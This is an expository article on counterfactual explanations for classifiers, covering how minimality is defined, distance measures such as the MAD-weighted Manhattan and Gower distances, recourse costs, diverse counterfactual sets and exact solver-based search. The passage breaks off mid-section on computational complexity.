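# Minimality in Counterfactual Explanations, from Tabular Models to Text Classifiers

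## What a counterfactual explanation is and what "minimal" can mean

A counterfactual explanation of a machine-learning model's decision describes an altered input that would have led the same model to a different decision. If a lender's model rejects an applicant, for example, the explanation might give an income at which the model would have approved the loan. The method works for any classifier, whether its inputs are rows in a table or pieces of text. Researchers usually require the altered input to be minimal, meaning that it differs from the original only as much as needed to change the decision. They define minimality differently, however, and two definitions can lead to different explanations of the same decision.

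### Classifiers, scores and decision boundaries

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers compute a score, such as the estimated probability that a loan applicant will default, and compare it with a threshold. Each recorded property of the input, such as income or age, is a feature. If each feature has its own axis, every possible applicant is a point in a space, and the classifier divides that space into regions that belong to different classes. The surface between these regions is the decision boundary. A change to the input can greatly affect the score, but it alters the decision only if it moves the point across this boundary.

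The threshold often depends on factors outside the model. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, describe a lender that accepts someone with a fairly high probability of default because the interest rate is also high. Explaining the score therefore differs from explaining the decision, and they argue that people affected by a system usually need the decision explained.

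### The loan example and the definition

The standard example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the lender would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. Wachter and colleagues were writing about European data protection law, and they wanted explanations that would help a person understand a decision, contest it, or obtain a different one later. A person can do all of this without following the internal workings of a model that may have millions of parameters.

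Their general definition follows the same pattern as the example. A model returned the output *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. If their values had been *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, and all other variables had stayed the same, it would have returned *p*′. An altered input is valid if the model gives it the intended class. Wachter and colleagues add that an ideal explanation alters the values as little as possible.

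A counterfactual explanation assumes that everything else stays the same, which limits what a reader can conclude from it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) describes a toy classifier that recommends an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, with a friend who likes reading, the classifier recommends the cinema. If the friend had liked skiing, it would have recommended the mountains. But on a mild day it recommends the cinema even for a friend who likes skiing, so the counterfactual is correct for the freezing day but doesn't hold for skiers in general.

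### Why a list of important features is not enough

A more familiar way to explain a model is to give each feature an importance score. Suppose a system refuses someone credit, and income and loan amount score highest. As Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe, the applicant still does not know whether changing either one would be enough to get approved, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would not be enough.

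They make the point precise with small artificial systems. Each has three features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, all present in the input, and returns a yes or a no. They measure importance with Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages over every possible order. One system returns a yes if A₁ or A₂ is present. Another returns a yes only if both are present. The importances for the two decisions are identical, at 0.5 for A₁, 0.5 for A₂ and 0 for A₃, but the counterfactuals differ. Changing the decision requires removing both A₁ and A₂ in the "or" system, but only one of them in the "and" system.

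Importances for the score can mislead even more. In the "or" system, A₃ adds so much to the underlying score that it receives the largest importance, 10 compared with 6 for each of the other two. Yet no change to A₃ can alter the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not consider this a fault in the importance methods, whose designers never meant them to explain decisions.

The same gap appears with text, where many explanation methods highlight the words that support a prediction. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) argue that highlights do not show what would have to be different for the model to predict a specific other class.

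### The closest possible world

Validity alone is a weak requirement, so a counterfactual explanation is also expected to make only a small change. Someone who asks why a model put a small house in the lower of two price classes could be given a description of a mansion. The model would no doubt put the mansion in the higher class, but this shows almost nothing about where the boundary between the classes lies. Validity is even easier to achieve with text, since replacing a hostile review with a glowing one will change the classifier's output. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes such changes as ones that "trivially flip predictions". A large change also mixes alterations that mattered with others that did nothing, and the reader cannot separate them.

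One source of the idea is philosophy. Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 published similar accounts of sentences of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their shared idea is that such a sentence is true when C holds in all the closest possible worlds in which A holds. Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual world. To judge what would have happened if a glass had dropped, we consider worlds much like ours in which it drops and ignore those in which a wizard has made it unbreakable.

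For a classifier, possible inputs replace Lewis's possible worlds, and a distance measure replaces similarity between worlds. Lewis starts from a supposition and asks what would follow from it, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts from a different decision and identifies the nearest input that would produce it.

The analogy brings two complications. One is that several worlds may be equally close, in which case Lewis's reading includes all of them. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a classifier with three yes-or-no features that returns 1 if the first two are both 1 or if the third is 1. The input (1, 0, 0) gets a 0. Distance is the number of features that differ, known as the Hamming distance. Of the three inputs one step away, two get a 1, namely (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). On Lewis's reading, the explanation is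 that the second feature or the third would have had to be 1. A contrastive explanation, the kind more common in formal work on classifiers, needs only one way to change the decision, so either feature is enough by itself. Most practical counterfactual methods also return single inputs, and a person who receives only one of the two may not know that the other exists.

There may also be no closest world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "limit assumption" for the premise that worlds cannot keep getting closer without end. Suppose a lender approves every income strictly above £45,000 and income can be any real number. Then there is no smallest sufficient income, because there is always a lower one that is still above £45,000. This problem does not arise if incomes are in whole pounds or if the set of possible inputs is finite.

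Wachter and colleagues borrow the phrase "closest possible world" but say little about what closeness is. They note that philosophers have long debated how to measure it without reaching agreement, and they leave the choice to the circumstances of each case. To compute examples, they use an objective function that combines the output they want with a distance from the original. They say that several different nearby worlds will often be more informative than the single closest one, since the smallest change may involve something the person cannot alter.

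### No causal model of the world

Lewis's counterfactuals involve whole possible worlds, in which one difference brings others with it. Wachter and colleagues use a more modest definition, which concerns what a model's output depends on and requires no knowledge of causes outside the model. Their example is a person who thinks someone is trustworthy because that someone is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief because the person would not hold it otherwise, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, an income of £30,000 can explain a loan refusal whether or not income predicts repayment.

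Counterfactual explanations of a system's decisions are easy to test. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the system can change the input and observe the output, which is seldom possible with causes in nature.

A drawback of this definition is that it treats features as independent of one another. In practice, a higher income often comes with a different job, so if the model also uses occupation, two of its inputs will change instead of one. Wachter and colleagues concede this and suggest that an explanation can vary income and career together when that is more realistic. They still think a full causal model is unnecessary for most purposes. Such models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay reader. They also argue that someone checking a file for mistakes does not need one, since it is reasonable to treat errors in different entries as independent.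 They allow that experts may need one, such as doctors choosing an intervention to move a patient out of a risk group. This defence is sound when the explanation is an account of what the model did, but weaker when the reader takes it as advice, because the result of following advice depends on what else changes when the reader acts.

### Three meanings of "minimal"

Amgoud and Cooper give separate formal definitions for three ideas that writers often run together under "the smallest change".

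For a classifier *f*, an original input *x* and an intended class *y*′, a counterfactual *x*′ is valid if *f*(*x*′) = *y*′. The *closest counterfactual* is the valid one that minimizes a chosen distance *d*(*x*, *x*′). Mayne and colleagues stress that any such measure of minimality requires a stated distance.

A *minimum-size change* is a valid change that alters the fewest features or, in a text, the fewest words, regardless of how far each feature moves. The general term for altering few features is sparsity.

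An *irreducible change* is a valid change that no longer flips the output if only part of it is made. Fernández-Loría and colleagues base their definition on this idea, which they take from David Martens and Foster Provost's 2014 work on documents. They fix a replacement value for every feature in advance, such as the average. A set of features then counts as an explanation if replacing all of them changes the decision but replacing any proper subset does not.

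Every minimum-size change is irreducible, because if some part of it were enough, that part would be a valid change with fewer alterations. However, an irreducible change is not always of minimum size. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, make the same distinction using the terms "cardinally minimal" and "subset-minimal", and describe the former as the much stronger guarantee.

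A small example shows the difference. A text has four words with weights 4, 2, 2 and 2, and a classifier adds up the weights and labels the text positive if the total is at least 5. The full text scores 10. The only permitted change is removing words.

| Words removed | Total left | Class | Irreducible? | Minimum size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 4 | 6 | positive | not valid | not valid |
| two of the 2s | 6 | positive | not valid | not valid |
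| the 4 and one 2 | 4 | negative | yes | yes |
| all three 2s | 4 | negative | yes | no |
| the 4 and two of the 2s | 2 | negative | no | no |

Removing one word is not enough to change the classification, so the minimum size is two. Three different pairs achieve it, because the 4 can be removed with any of the 2s. Removing all three 2s takes one word more than necessary, but this set is still irreducible, because putting any of them back brings the total to at least 6 and makes the text positive again. Both explanations are correct. A reader learns from the pair that removing two words can change the classification, and from the three 2s that the heaviest word cannot keep the text positive by itself.

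The closest change depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the number of words removed, the closest counterfactuals are the minimum-size ones. If it is the total weight removed, the pairs and the three 2s tie at 6. If it is the sum of the squared weights, each pair has a distance of 16 + 4 = 20 and the three 2s have a distance of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, so the three 2s are the closest counterfactual even though they are not of minimum size. A distance can also distinguish between changes of equal size. In the outings example, the classifier recommends the beach on a hot day, and either a mild or a freezing temperature would change that. Each alters one feature, so both are of minimum size, but if mild is nearer to hot than freezing is, only the mild day is closest.

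The definition of an irreducible change also leaves open what counts as "part" of a change. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings total at least £50,000, and an applicant has an income of £30,000 and savings of £5,000. Raising income by £10,000 and savings by £5,000 is just enough, and neither rise is enough alone. Fernández-Loría and colleagues hold the new values fixed, so under their definition this change is irreducible. Amgoud and Cooper compare sets of features and allow the smaller set to take any new values. Under their definition the change is not irreducible, because raising income alone by £15,000 would also be enough. The two definitions agree when words can only be kept or removed, as in the four-word text, because each word can then be changed in only one way.

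### Edit distance

A text can also be changed by inserting or substituting words, so counting removed words is not enough. The usual measure is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The edit distance between "the film was dull" and "the film was not dull" is 1. To compare texts of different lengths, Ross and colleagues divide this distance by the number of words in the original, which gives 1/4 in this example.

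Allowing more kinds of changes can lower the minimum. In the four-word text, no single removal flips the class, but a single substitution can. If a word with a weight of −2 replaces the word with a weight of 4, the total falls from 10 to 4 and the text becomes negative at an edit distance of 1.

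## Choosing a distance for tabular data

Edit distance is simple because every edit counts as one word. Features in a table come in different units, so measuring the distance between two rows requires deciding how many pounds of income equal one year of age. This choice can completely change an explanation. When Wachter and colleagues explained the same five predictions under three distances, one distance produced a grade average below zero and another changed no student's grades.

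### The objective and how to minimize it

For an input *x*, a model *f* and a target output *y*′, Wachter and colleagues find the counterfactual *x*′ by solving

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The squared term measures how far the model's output is from the target, and *d* measures how far the candidate is from the original. The multiplier λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to *d*. When λ is small, the best candidate stays near the original, but its output may miss the target. Raising λ brings the output closer to the target, even if that requires a larger change to the input.

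Maximizing over λ rules out any candidate that misses the target, because its squared term is positive and an ever larger λ makes the total grow without limit. The minimum is therefore the nearest candidate that hits the target exactly. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) states this version directly as minimizing the cost of the change, on condition that the model returns the intended class.

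Wachter and colleagues solve for *x*′ at one value of λ, then keep raising λ and solving again until the output is close enough to the target. Suppose, for example, that the score starts at 0, the target is 1, and each unit of distance raises the score by 1. The best candidate then scores 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.9 when λ is 5, and 0.99 when λ is 50. If a miss of 0.05 is acceptable, the search can stop when λ reaches 10. The best candidate always falls slightly short of the target, so someone explaining a classifier's decision should aim a little beyond the threshold.

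The search resembles training, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's internal weights until its outputs fit the data, except that the search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a common training algorithm, and found that any algorithm able to train the model seemed to work equally well. Because a search can settle on a local minimum, which is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

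The squared term suits a target score better than a target class. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose score is above 0.5, and the target is 1. A candidate that scores 0.6 is already valid, but it still incurs a penalty, and raising λ pushes it further from the original for no benefit. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) replace the squared term with a hinge loss, a penalty that falls to zero once the score is safely past the threshold (at a probability of about 0.73 in their version). They report that other penalties could drive features such as income to their extreme values, and that the hinge loss did not.

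### The weighted Manhattan distance

The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between two inputs, feature by feature. Wachter and colleagues divide each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much the feature usually varies:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median of the distances between each person's value and the feature's median. For incomes of £20,000, £26,000, £30,000, £38,000 and £90,000, the median is £30,000. The distances from it are £10,000, £4,000, £0, £8,000 and £60,000, so the MAD is £8,000. The standard deviation of these incomes is about £25,000, mostly because of the highest earner. If that person earned £900,000 instead, the standard deviation would rise to about £350,000 and the MAD would not change. Wachter and colleagues chose the MAD because it is resistant to outliers.

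Now consider an applicant with an income of £30,000, savings of £5,000 and four credit cards. For illustration, let the MADs be £8,000, £2,000 and one card. Raising income to £42,000 and savings to £6,000 gives a distance of

12,000/8,000 + 1,000/2,000 + 0/1 = 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 2

Cancelling three cards and changing nothing else gives a distance of 3. If the lender would accept either this change or the first one, the first is closer even though it alters more features.

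Despite this example, the Manhattan distance tends to favour changes to few features. Suppose an applicant's score must rise by 3 points. One MAD of extra income adds 3 points, and one MAD of extra savings adds 1 point. The applicant can reach the target by raising income alone by one MAD, or by raising income by 0.9 MADs and savings by 0.3. The Manhattan distances are 1 and 1.2, so changing income alone is better. The squared Euclidean distance, which sums the squared differences, gives 1 and 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, so changing both is better. Squaring makes a small change add very little to the distance, which favours many small changes. Under the Manhattan distance, every MAD adds the same amount, so there is no reason to change any feature except the most effective one.

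Dandl and Molnar, in the textbook chapter *06.1 example based counterfactual*, object that the Manhattan distance does not favor sparse changes. After scaling, raising ten features by 1 gives the same distance as raising one feature by 10. They are right about the distance by itself, but Wachter and colleagues make their claim about the distance combined with a model, which does favor sparse changes when some features affect the prediction more than others. If two features are equally effective, every way of dividing the change between them gives the same distance. Someone who needs the fewest features changed therefore has to require that explicitly.

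### Five law students under three distances

Wachter and colleagues tested the distances on data about law students. They trained a small neural network to predict a student's average grade in the first year from three features: race (coded as 0 for white and 1 for black), grade average before law school, and law school entrance exam score. Even this network has 941 weights, too many for a reader to follow. For each student, they asked what would have to be different for the network to predict exactly 0, which represents the average student.

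The network treats its inputs as ordinary numbers, so the first search also varied race continuously. Under the plain squared Euclidean distance, it returned meaningless values of race, from −1.0 to 0.9. Limiting race to the range from 0 to 1 would still have allowed fractions, so Wachter and colleagues ran the search twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. Each cell of the table lists the resulting grade average, exam score and race.

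| Student | Predicted score | Original | Plain Euclidean | Normalized Euclidean | Weighted Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0, white | 1.5, 38.4, white | 3.0, 34.0, white | 3.1, 34.0, white |
| 2 | 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0, white | −1.6, 45.9, white | 3.5, 33.1, white | 3.7, 32.4, white |
| 3 | −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0, black | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.4, 33.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| 4 | −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5, black | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.6, 35.7, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
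| 5 | −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3, white | 8.4, 20.6, white | 2.9, 34.1, white | 2.7, 34.9, white |

Under the plain Euclidean distance, the second student would need a grade average of −1.6 and the fifth would need 8.4, both impossible on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. This happens because the distance counts a point of grade average the same as a point on the exam, although a grade point is a much larger difference between students. For the fifth student, the impossible change has a squared distance of 5.7² + 2.3², or about 38. Raising only the exam score to 34.9, as in the last column, has a squared distance of 16.6², or about 276.

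Dividing each feature's difference by its standard deviation fixes this. No grade average then changes by more than 0.2, and most of the change is in the exam score. The printed formula mistakenly divides each squared difference by the standard deviation. Normalizing each feature, as the text describes, requires dividing the squared difference by the variance.

The weighted Manhattan distance gives almost the same exam scores but leaves all five grade averages unchanged, so each explanation is short enough to state in a sentence. The first student, whose predicted grade was above average, would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34.0. The third would have had an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white.

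### What a change of race shows

Under all three distances, both black students become white in their counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the network's treatment of these students depends on race. This inference relies on minimality. If race had made no difference to the prediction, restoring the student's original race would have produced a closer valid counterfactual. A counterfactual that was valid but not minimal would not support the conclusion, because it might change race unnecessarily.

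The counterfactuals for the three white students leave race unchanged, but race may still have affected those predictions. The same network made the predictions for the two black students, whose counterfactuals did change race. A counterfactual shows one way of changing an output, and a feature can affect the output without being part of that change. Suppose a lender approves white applicants who earn at least £40,000 and black applicants who earn at least £45,000. A white applicant who earns £30,000 would be told that an income of £40,000 would have been enough. The explanation doesn't mention race, although race determined which threshold applied.

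Wachter and colleagues limit the legal weight of such evidence. A decision that depends on race may be discriminatory, but some circumstances may justify using race. They think analyzing many decisions statistically is generally a better way to find systematic bias than explaining individual ones.

### Diabetes risk and the authors' reservations

In a second experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a similar network to predict diabetes risk for women of Pima heritage from a larger set of eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They searched for changes that would have given each woman a risk score of 0.5, using the weighted Manhattan distance and keeping every variable within the range seen in the training data. Two of their three published explanations change only blood insulin, and the third changes insulin and glucose. All three reach a score of 0.51,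 slightly above the target.

They compare these results with the risk factors that doctors quote, such as a body mass index above 40. Unlike a general risk factor, a counterfactual takes the rest of a patient's record into account. The experiment shows only that the method can produce short explanations on this data. It did not test whether changing a patient's insulin level would reduce her risk of diabetes.

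Wachter and colleagues describe the weighted Manhattan distance as a first choice, to be refined for each subject and task. They often prefer to give several diverse counterfactuals, because the smallest change may be one that the person cannot make. They suggest that the random restarts, which produce different results, could supply these counterfactuals. Which ones to give may depend on what the person can do, how likely a change is in the real world, and what the law requires the organization to disclose.

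### Categories, ranges and counts

The MAD fails when more than half of the people share one value of a feature. The median is then that value, most distances from it are zero, and so the MAD is zero. This happens with any yes-or-no feature unless the two groups are exactly equal in size. It also happens with numerical features such as investment income, if most people have none. The benchmark in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) replaces a zero MAD with a unit specified for the feature or, if no unit is specified, with 0.000001. Dividing by 0.000001 turns a change of 1 into a distance of one million, and some features do contribute very large distances in the benchmark. A difference in average distance between methods could therefore be due to one such feature.

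Categorical features also make the search take more computation. Fixing race at each of its two values takes two runs, and each additional categorical feature multiplies the number of runs by its number of values. Dandl and Molnar calculate that six features with ten values each would require a million runs.

A common alternative for mixed data is Gower's distance, which averages a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in *counterfactuals*, a description of a software package for the programming language R, give the formula:

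*d*(*x*, *x*′) = (1/*p*) Σⱼ δⱼ

Here *p* is the number of features. For a numerical feature, δⱼ is the absolute difference between the two values divided by the feature's range in the data. For a categorical feature, δⱼ is 0 if the values are the same and 1 if they differ. Suppose the features are income, savings and housing, and incomes range from £10,000 to £110,000. Raising income from £30,000 to £45,000 contributes 15,000/100,000 = 0.15, and changing from renting to owning a home contributes 1. If savings stay the same, the distance is (0.15 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.38.

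Gower's distance avoids the problem of a zero MAD, but a change of category counts as much as moving a number across its entire range. The range is also very sensitive to outliers. If one person in the data earned £1,010,000, the same £15,000 rise would contribute only 0.015. Mayne and colleagues nevertheless use Gower's distance to judge language models' counterfactuals, after converting ordered categories to ranks so that neighbouring categories are closer than distant ones.

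Mothilal and colleagues considered basing the distance between categories on how common each value is in the data. They rejected the idea because frequency does not reflect how hard a value is to obtain. A new degree, for example, is hard to obtain whether or not many people have one. They instead set the distance to 0 if the categories match and 1 if they differ, as in Gower's distance.

Neither Gower's distance nor the weighted Manhattan distance counts how many features changed. The count is easy to define but ignores the size of each change. *GeCo* (2021), a system for finding counterfactuals quickly, uses a weighted combination of the number of changed features, the average change and the largest change. This discourages both long lists of changes and very large individual changes.

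Mothilal and colleagues leave the number of changed features out of their objective because it changes in whole steps, which makes it hard to minimize by small adjustments. They first find a valid counterfactual, then restore slightly altered numerical features to their original values, one at a time, as long as the counterfactual remains valid. This removes unnecessary small changes, but the result may still be reducible because the procedure does not try to undo large changes or changes to categorical features.

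### Costs that reflect effort

The MAD, the range and the count all describe data, but someone who wants a different decision needs to know how hard each change would be. The steps a person can take to obtain a different decision are called recourse. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) restricts the search to changes a person could make. For example, people can't alter their age, and they can acquire a doctorate but not lose one.

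They then measure cost in percentiles of the population. One of their cost functions is the largest percentile shift in any feature. If the cheapest valid change costs 0.25, the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more, and no easier route exists. Another adds up logarithms, so that a change becomes more expensive as a person approaches the top of the distribution. Moving from the 90th percentile of income to the 95th halves the share of people who earn more, from 10% to 5%, and costs log 2, or about 0.69. Moving from the 50th to the 55th reduces that share from 50% to 45% and costs about 0.11. (The formula as printed gives these values with a minus sign.)

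This kind of cost can also help assess the model. Ustun and colleagues trained two credit classifiers, one on a full dataset and one on the same data without anyone under 35, and set each to approve a tenth of applicants. Among young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first classifier and 0.66 under the second. The typical young applicant would therefore have to move some feature by at least 66 percentiles for the second classifier to approve them.

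Percentiles still treat a given shift as equally hard in every feature unless an expert adjusts them. Rawal and Lakkaraju, in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024), avoid this assumption by using people's judgements of which of two features is easier to change. They fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each feature a strength β and sets the probability that feature *f* is easier to change than feature *g* at e^β_f / (e^β_f + e^β_g). The cost of a feature is −β. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), found that methods using this model performed best in their benchmark, but only after large language models supplied additional judgements in place of people.

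People disagree about how much effort a change takes, so a single set of weights may not suit everyone. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people pairs of possible changes to a rejected loan application. One change in each pair was closer under a plain Manhattan distance, and the other was closer under weights the researchers chose to represent effort. Participants preferred the change that was closer under the plain distance about 64% of the time, which is not strong support for that distance. One participant ranked credit score as the second easiest of five features to change, and another ranked it as the hardest.

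In a further study with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues estimated weights for each person and added limits beyond which that person would reject a change. The resulting model predicted people's choices with 84% accuracy, but it needs answers from each person in advance, which a lender explaining thousands of decisions may not have.

The standard distances ignore effort, and they also treat features as independent. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (Williams, Katakkar and colleagues, 2024) derives a distance that can reflect dependencies between features by treating the original and the counterfactual as a pair drawn together from the data. However, a method that uses such a distance may look poor in comparisons. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that most evaluations measure results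 with the Manhattan, Euclidean or Gower distance, so a method that minimizes anything else is bound to score badly.

### Sets of diverse counterfactuals

If nobody knows which changes a person would find easy, an explanation can offer several. Dandl and colleagues argue that a set of counterfactuals is more likely than a single one to include an option that suits the person's unstated preferences. Ustun and colleagues build a list, called a flipset, by finding the smallest valid change, excluding that combination of features, and searching again. In their example, a rejected applicant could reduce the number of credit cards from five to three, reduce debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

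Mothilal and colleagues instead search for the whole set at once. Their method, DiCE, minimizes the average hinge loss plus the average distance from the original, minus a diversity score. The diversity score is the determinant of a matrix with an entry of 1/(1 + distance) for each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals at a distance *D*, this equals 1 − 1/(1 + *D*)². Identical counterfactuals score 0, a distance of 1 gives 0.75 and a distance of 3 gives about 0.94. Separating two similar counterfactuals therefore raises the score much more than moving two different ones further apart.

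Mothilal and colleagues compared DiCE with random restarts, which Wachter and colleagues had suggested as a way to generate diverse counterfactuals. They used 500 inputs from each of four datasets, covering income, bail and two kinds of credit decision. Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even at ten per input. On the bail data, most of the ten from random restarts were duplicates or invalid. That dataset has only one numerical feature, so separate searches were less able to produce different counterfactuals.

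Because DiCE also sought diversity, its counterfactuals were on average further from the original than those of the methods that minimized distance alone. In one example, the model placed an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education in the lower of two income classes. One of her counterfactuals was a married man of 65 with a master's degree. Another kept her age and sex but made her married, gave her a professional degree and raised her working week from 45 hours to 57. Mothilal and colleagues let users fix features or limit their range, which would exclude the first counterfactual.

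They also tested how much someone could infer from a set of counterfactuals. In place of a person, they used a simple classifier that gives each new input the class of its nearest example. Its only examples were the original input and its counterfactuals. It predicted the model's decisions on inputs near the original about as well as LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model to thousands of samples. This suggests that a few counterfactuals can reveal a good deal about the decision boundary, though a person may not generalize from examples in the same way.

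Later methods have not removed the conflict between these aims. *DiCoFlex* (2025) reports greater diversity than DiCE and small changes to numerical features, but slightly worse sparsity, and found no method that was best on every measure. Someone using a weighted total must decide in advance how much weight to give each aim. Dandl and colleagues describe an alternative called MOC, which keeps validity, distance, number of changes and plausibility as separate objectives. It returns every candidate it finds, except those for which another candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

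Dandl and Molnar give an example of the choice between a smaller distance and a closer resemblance to real data. A model gave a 58-year-old woman a 24% probability of being a good credit risk, and they looked for changes that would raise it above 50%. One option changed her job to a skilled one and shortened her loan by 20 months, at a Gower distance of 0.108. Another changed four features, at a distance of 0.204, but resembled a real customer in the data much more closely. One of those four changes was her sex, to male, which Dandl and Molnar take as a sign of gender bias in the model.

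## Searching for the smallest change

The chosen distance determines which counterfactual is closest, but a search method still has to find it. Most search methods return a valid counterfactual without showing that no closer one exists. Some solvers can prove this, but the proof can take hours even for a small neural network.

### Local and global minima

Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least £50,000 or savings of at least £12,000. An applicant has an income of £30,000 and savings of £5,000, and the MADs are again £8,000 for income and £2,000 for savings. The weighted Manhattan distance is 20,000/8,000 = 2.5 for raising income to the threshold and 7,000/2,000 = 3.5 for raising savings to the threshold. The closest counterfactual therefore raises income.

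A gradient search, such as the one Wachter and colleagues used, repeatedly makes the small adjustment that improves the objective fastest. If the model's score at first rises more steeply with savings than with income, the search raises savings and stops at a distance of 3.5. Slightly lower savings would make the counterfactual invalid, and a slightly higher income would add to the distance. No small adjustment helps, so the search has reached a local minimum, although the global minimum is at a distance of 2.5.

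Any valid counterfactual puts an upper bound on the smallest distance. This search found one at 3.5, so the smallest distance is at most 3.5. A restart from another point might lower the bound to 2.5, but it could not rule out another counterfactual at a distance of 2. Artelt and colleagues report the same limitation for evolutionary methods, which repeatedly alter a population of candidates and keep the best. These methods are the usual choice for decision trees and other models that have no gradient.

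The exception is a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also global. Finding the closest counterfactual is convex under the usual distances for a linear classifier with numerical features, but generally not for a neural network.

### Exact search with a solver

Proving that a counterfactual is the closest requires both a lower and an upper bound on the smallest distance. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) obtains both with a method called MACE. The method translates the model into a logical formula, adds a formula for the distance, and passes the result to a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none.

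For a decision tree, the formula lists the conditions along each path and the class at its end. Neural networks take more work. Many use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum *z* and output *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula needs two cases for each of these neurons, so a network with 20 of them has up to 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of cases. The solver can often rule out many at once, but the maximum number of combinations doubles with every extra neuron.

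MACE then narrows down the smallest distance by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Suppose distances run from 0 to 1 and the smallest is 0.3. The solver finds a valid counterfactual within 0.5, proves that none exists within 0.25, and finds one within 0.375 and then within 0.3125. After these four steps, the smallest distance is known to lie between 0.25 and 0.3125. Ten steps narrow the range to less than 0.001, and 17 to less than 0.00001. If the distance is the number of changed features, a modest number of steps gives the exact answer.

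Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on 500 people from each of three datasets, covering income, credit and bail. The table gives the range of the average time per person across the datasets and three distance measures, for a gap of 0.00001.

| Model | Average time per counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a linear classifier) | 0.7 to 25 seconds |
| Decision tree | 9 to 35 seconds |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 17 to 108 seconds |
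| Neural network with 20 hidden neurons | 100 seconds to 12 hours |

These times come from a general-purpose solver on a single processor. Karimi and colleagues expected specialized tools for verifying neural networks to be faster.

A simple alternative is to search the data for the nearest real person who received the other decision. For the neural network, MACE's counterfactuals were on average 60% to 96% closer than these neighbors on the income and credit data, but only 1% to 3% closer on the bail data. The bail data has just five features, so a close match probably existed for most people. Karimi and colleagues did not compare MACE with gradient search, so their results do not show how far from the true minimum a typical gradient search ends.

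Restrictions are easy to add because each one is another clause in the formula. For a random forest trained on the income data, about a fifth of the closest counterfactuals changed the person's age when distance was measured as the average change across features. Forbidding changes to age roughly doubled their distance. Since the search finds the closest counterfactual to within a tiny gap, the increase comes from the forest and not from a failure to find closer alternatives.

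Integer programming, another exact approach, minimizes a quantity subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A linear classifier fits this form well because its approval rule is a single inequality. The solver first drops the whole-number restriction, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the distance. It then splits the problem into cases until the best solution found matches the bound.

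*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) uses integer programming for features that can hold either a number or a special code. A field might record the months since a missed payment, or −1 for someone who has never missed one. An ordinary search could return −0.5, which means nothing. Russell's constraints guarantee a meaningful value without a separate search for every code.

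Both approaches require the model's full internal description. Someone who can only submit inputs and observe decisions cannot use them.

### The minimum-change problem

The long times for neural networks could simply reflect a slow solver. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show that there is a deeper obstacle. They consider models with yes-or-no features and measure distance by the number of features that differ. Their problem, Minimum Change Required, is:

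Given a model *M*, an input *x* and a whole number *k*, is there an input *y* with *d*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *k* and *M*(*y*) ≠ *M*(*x*)?

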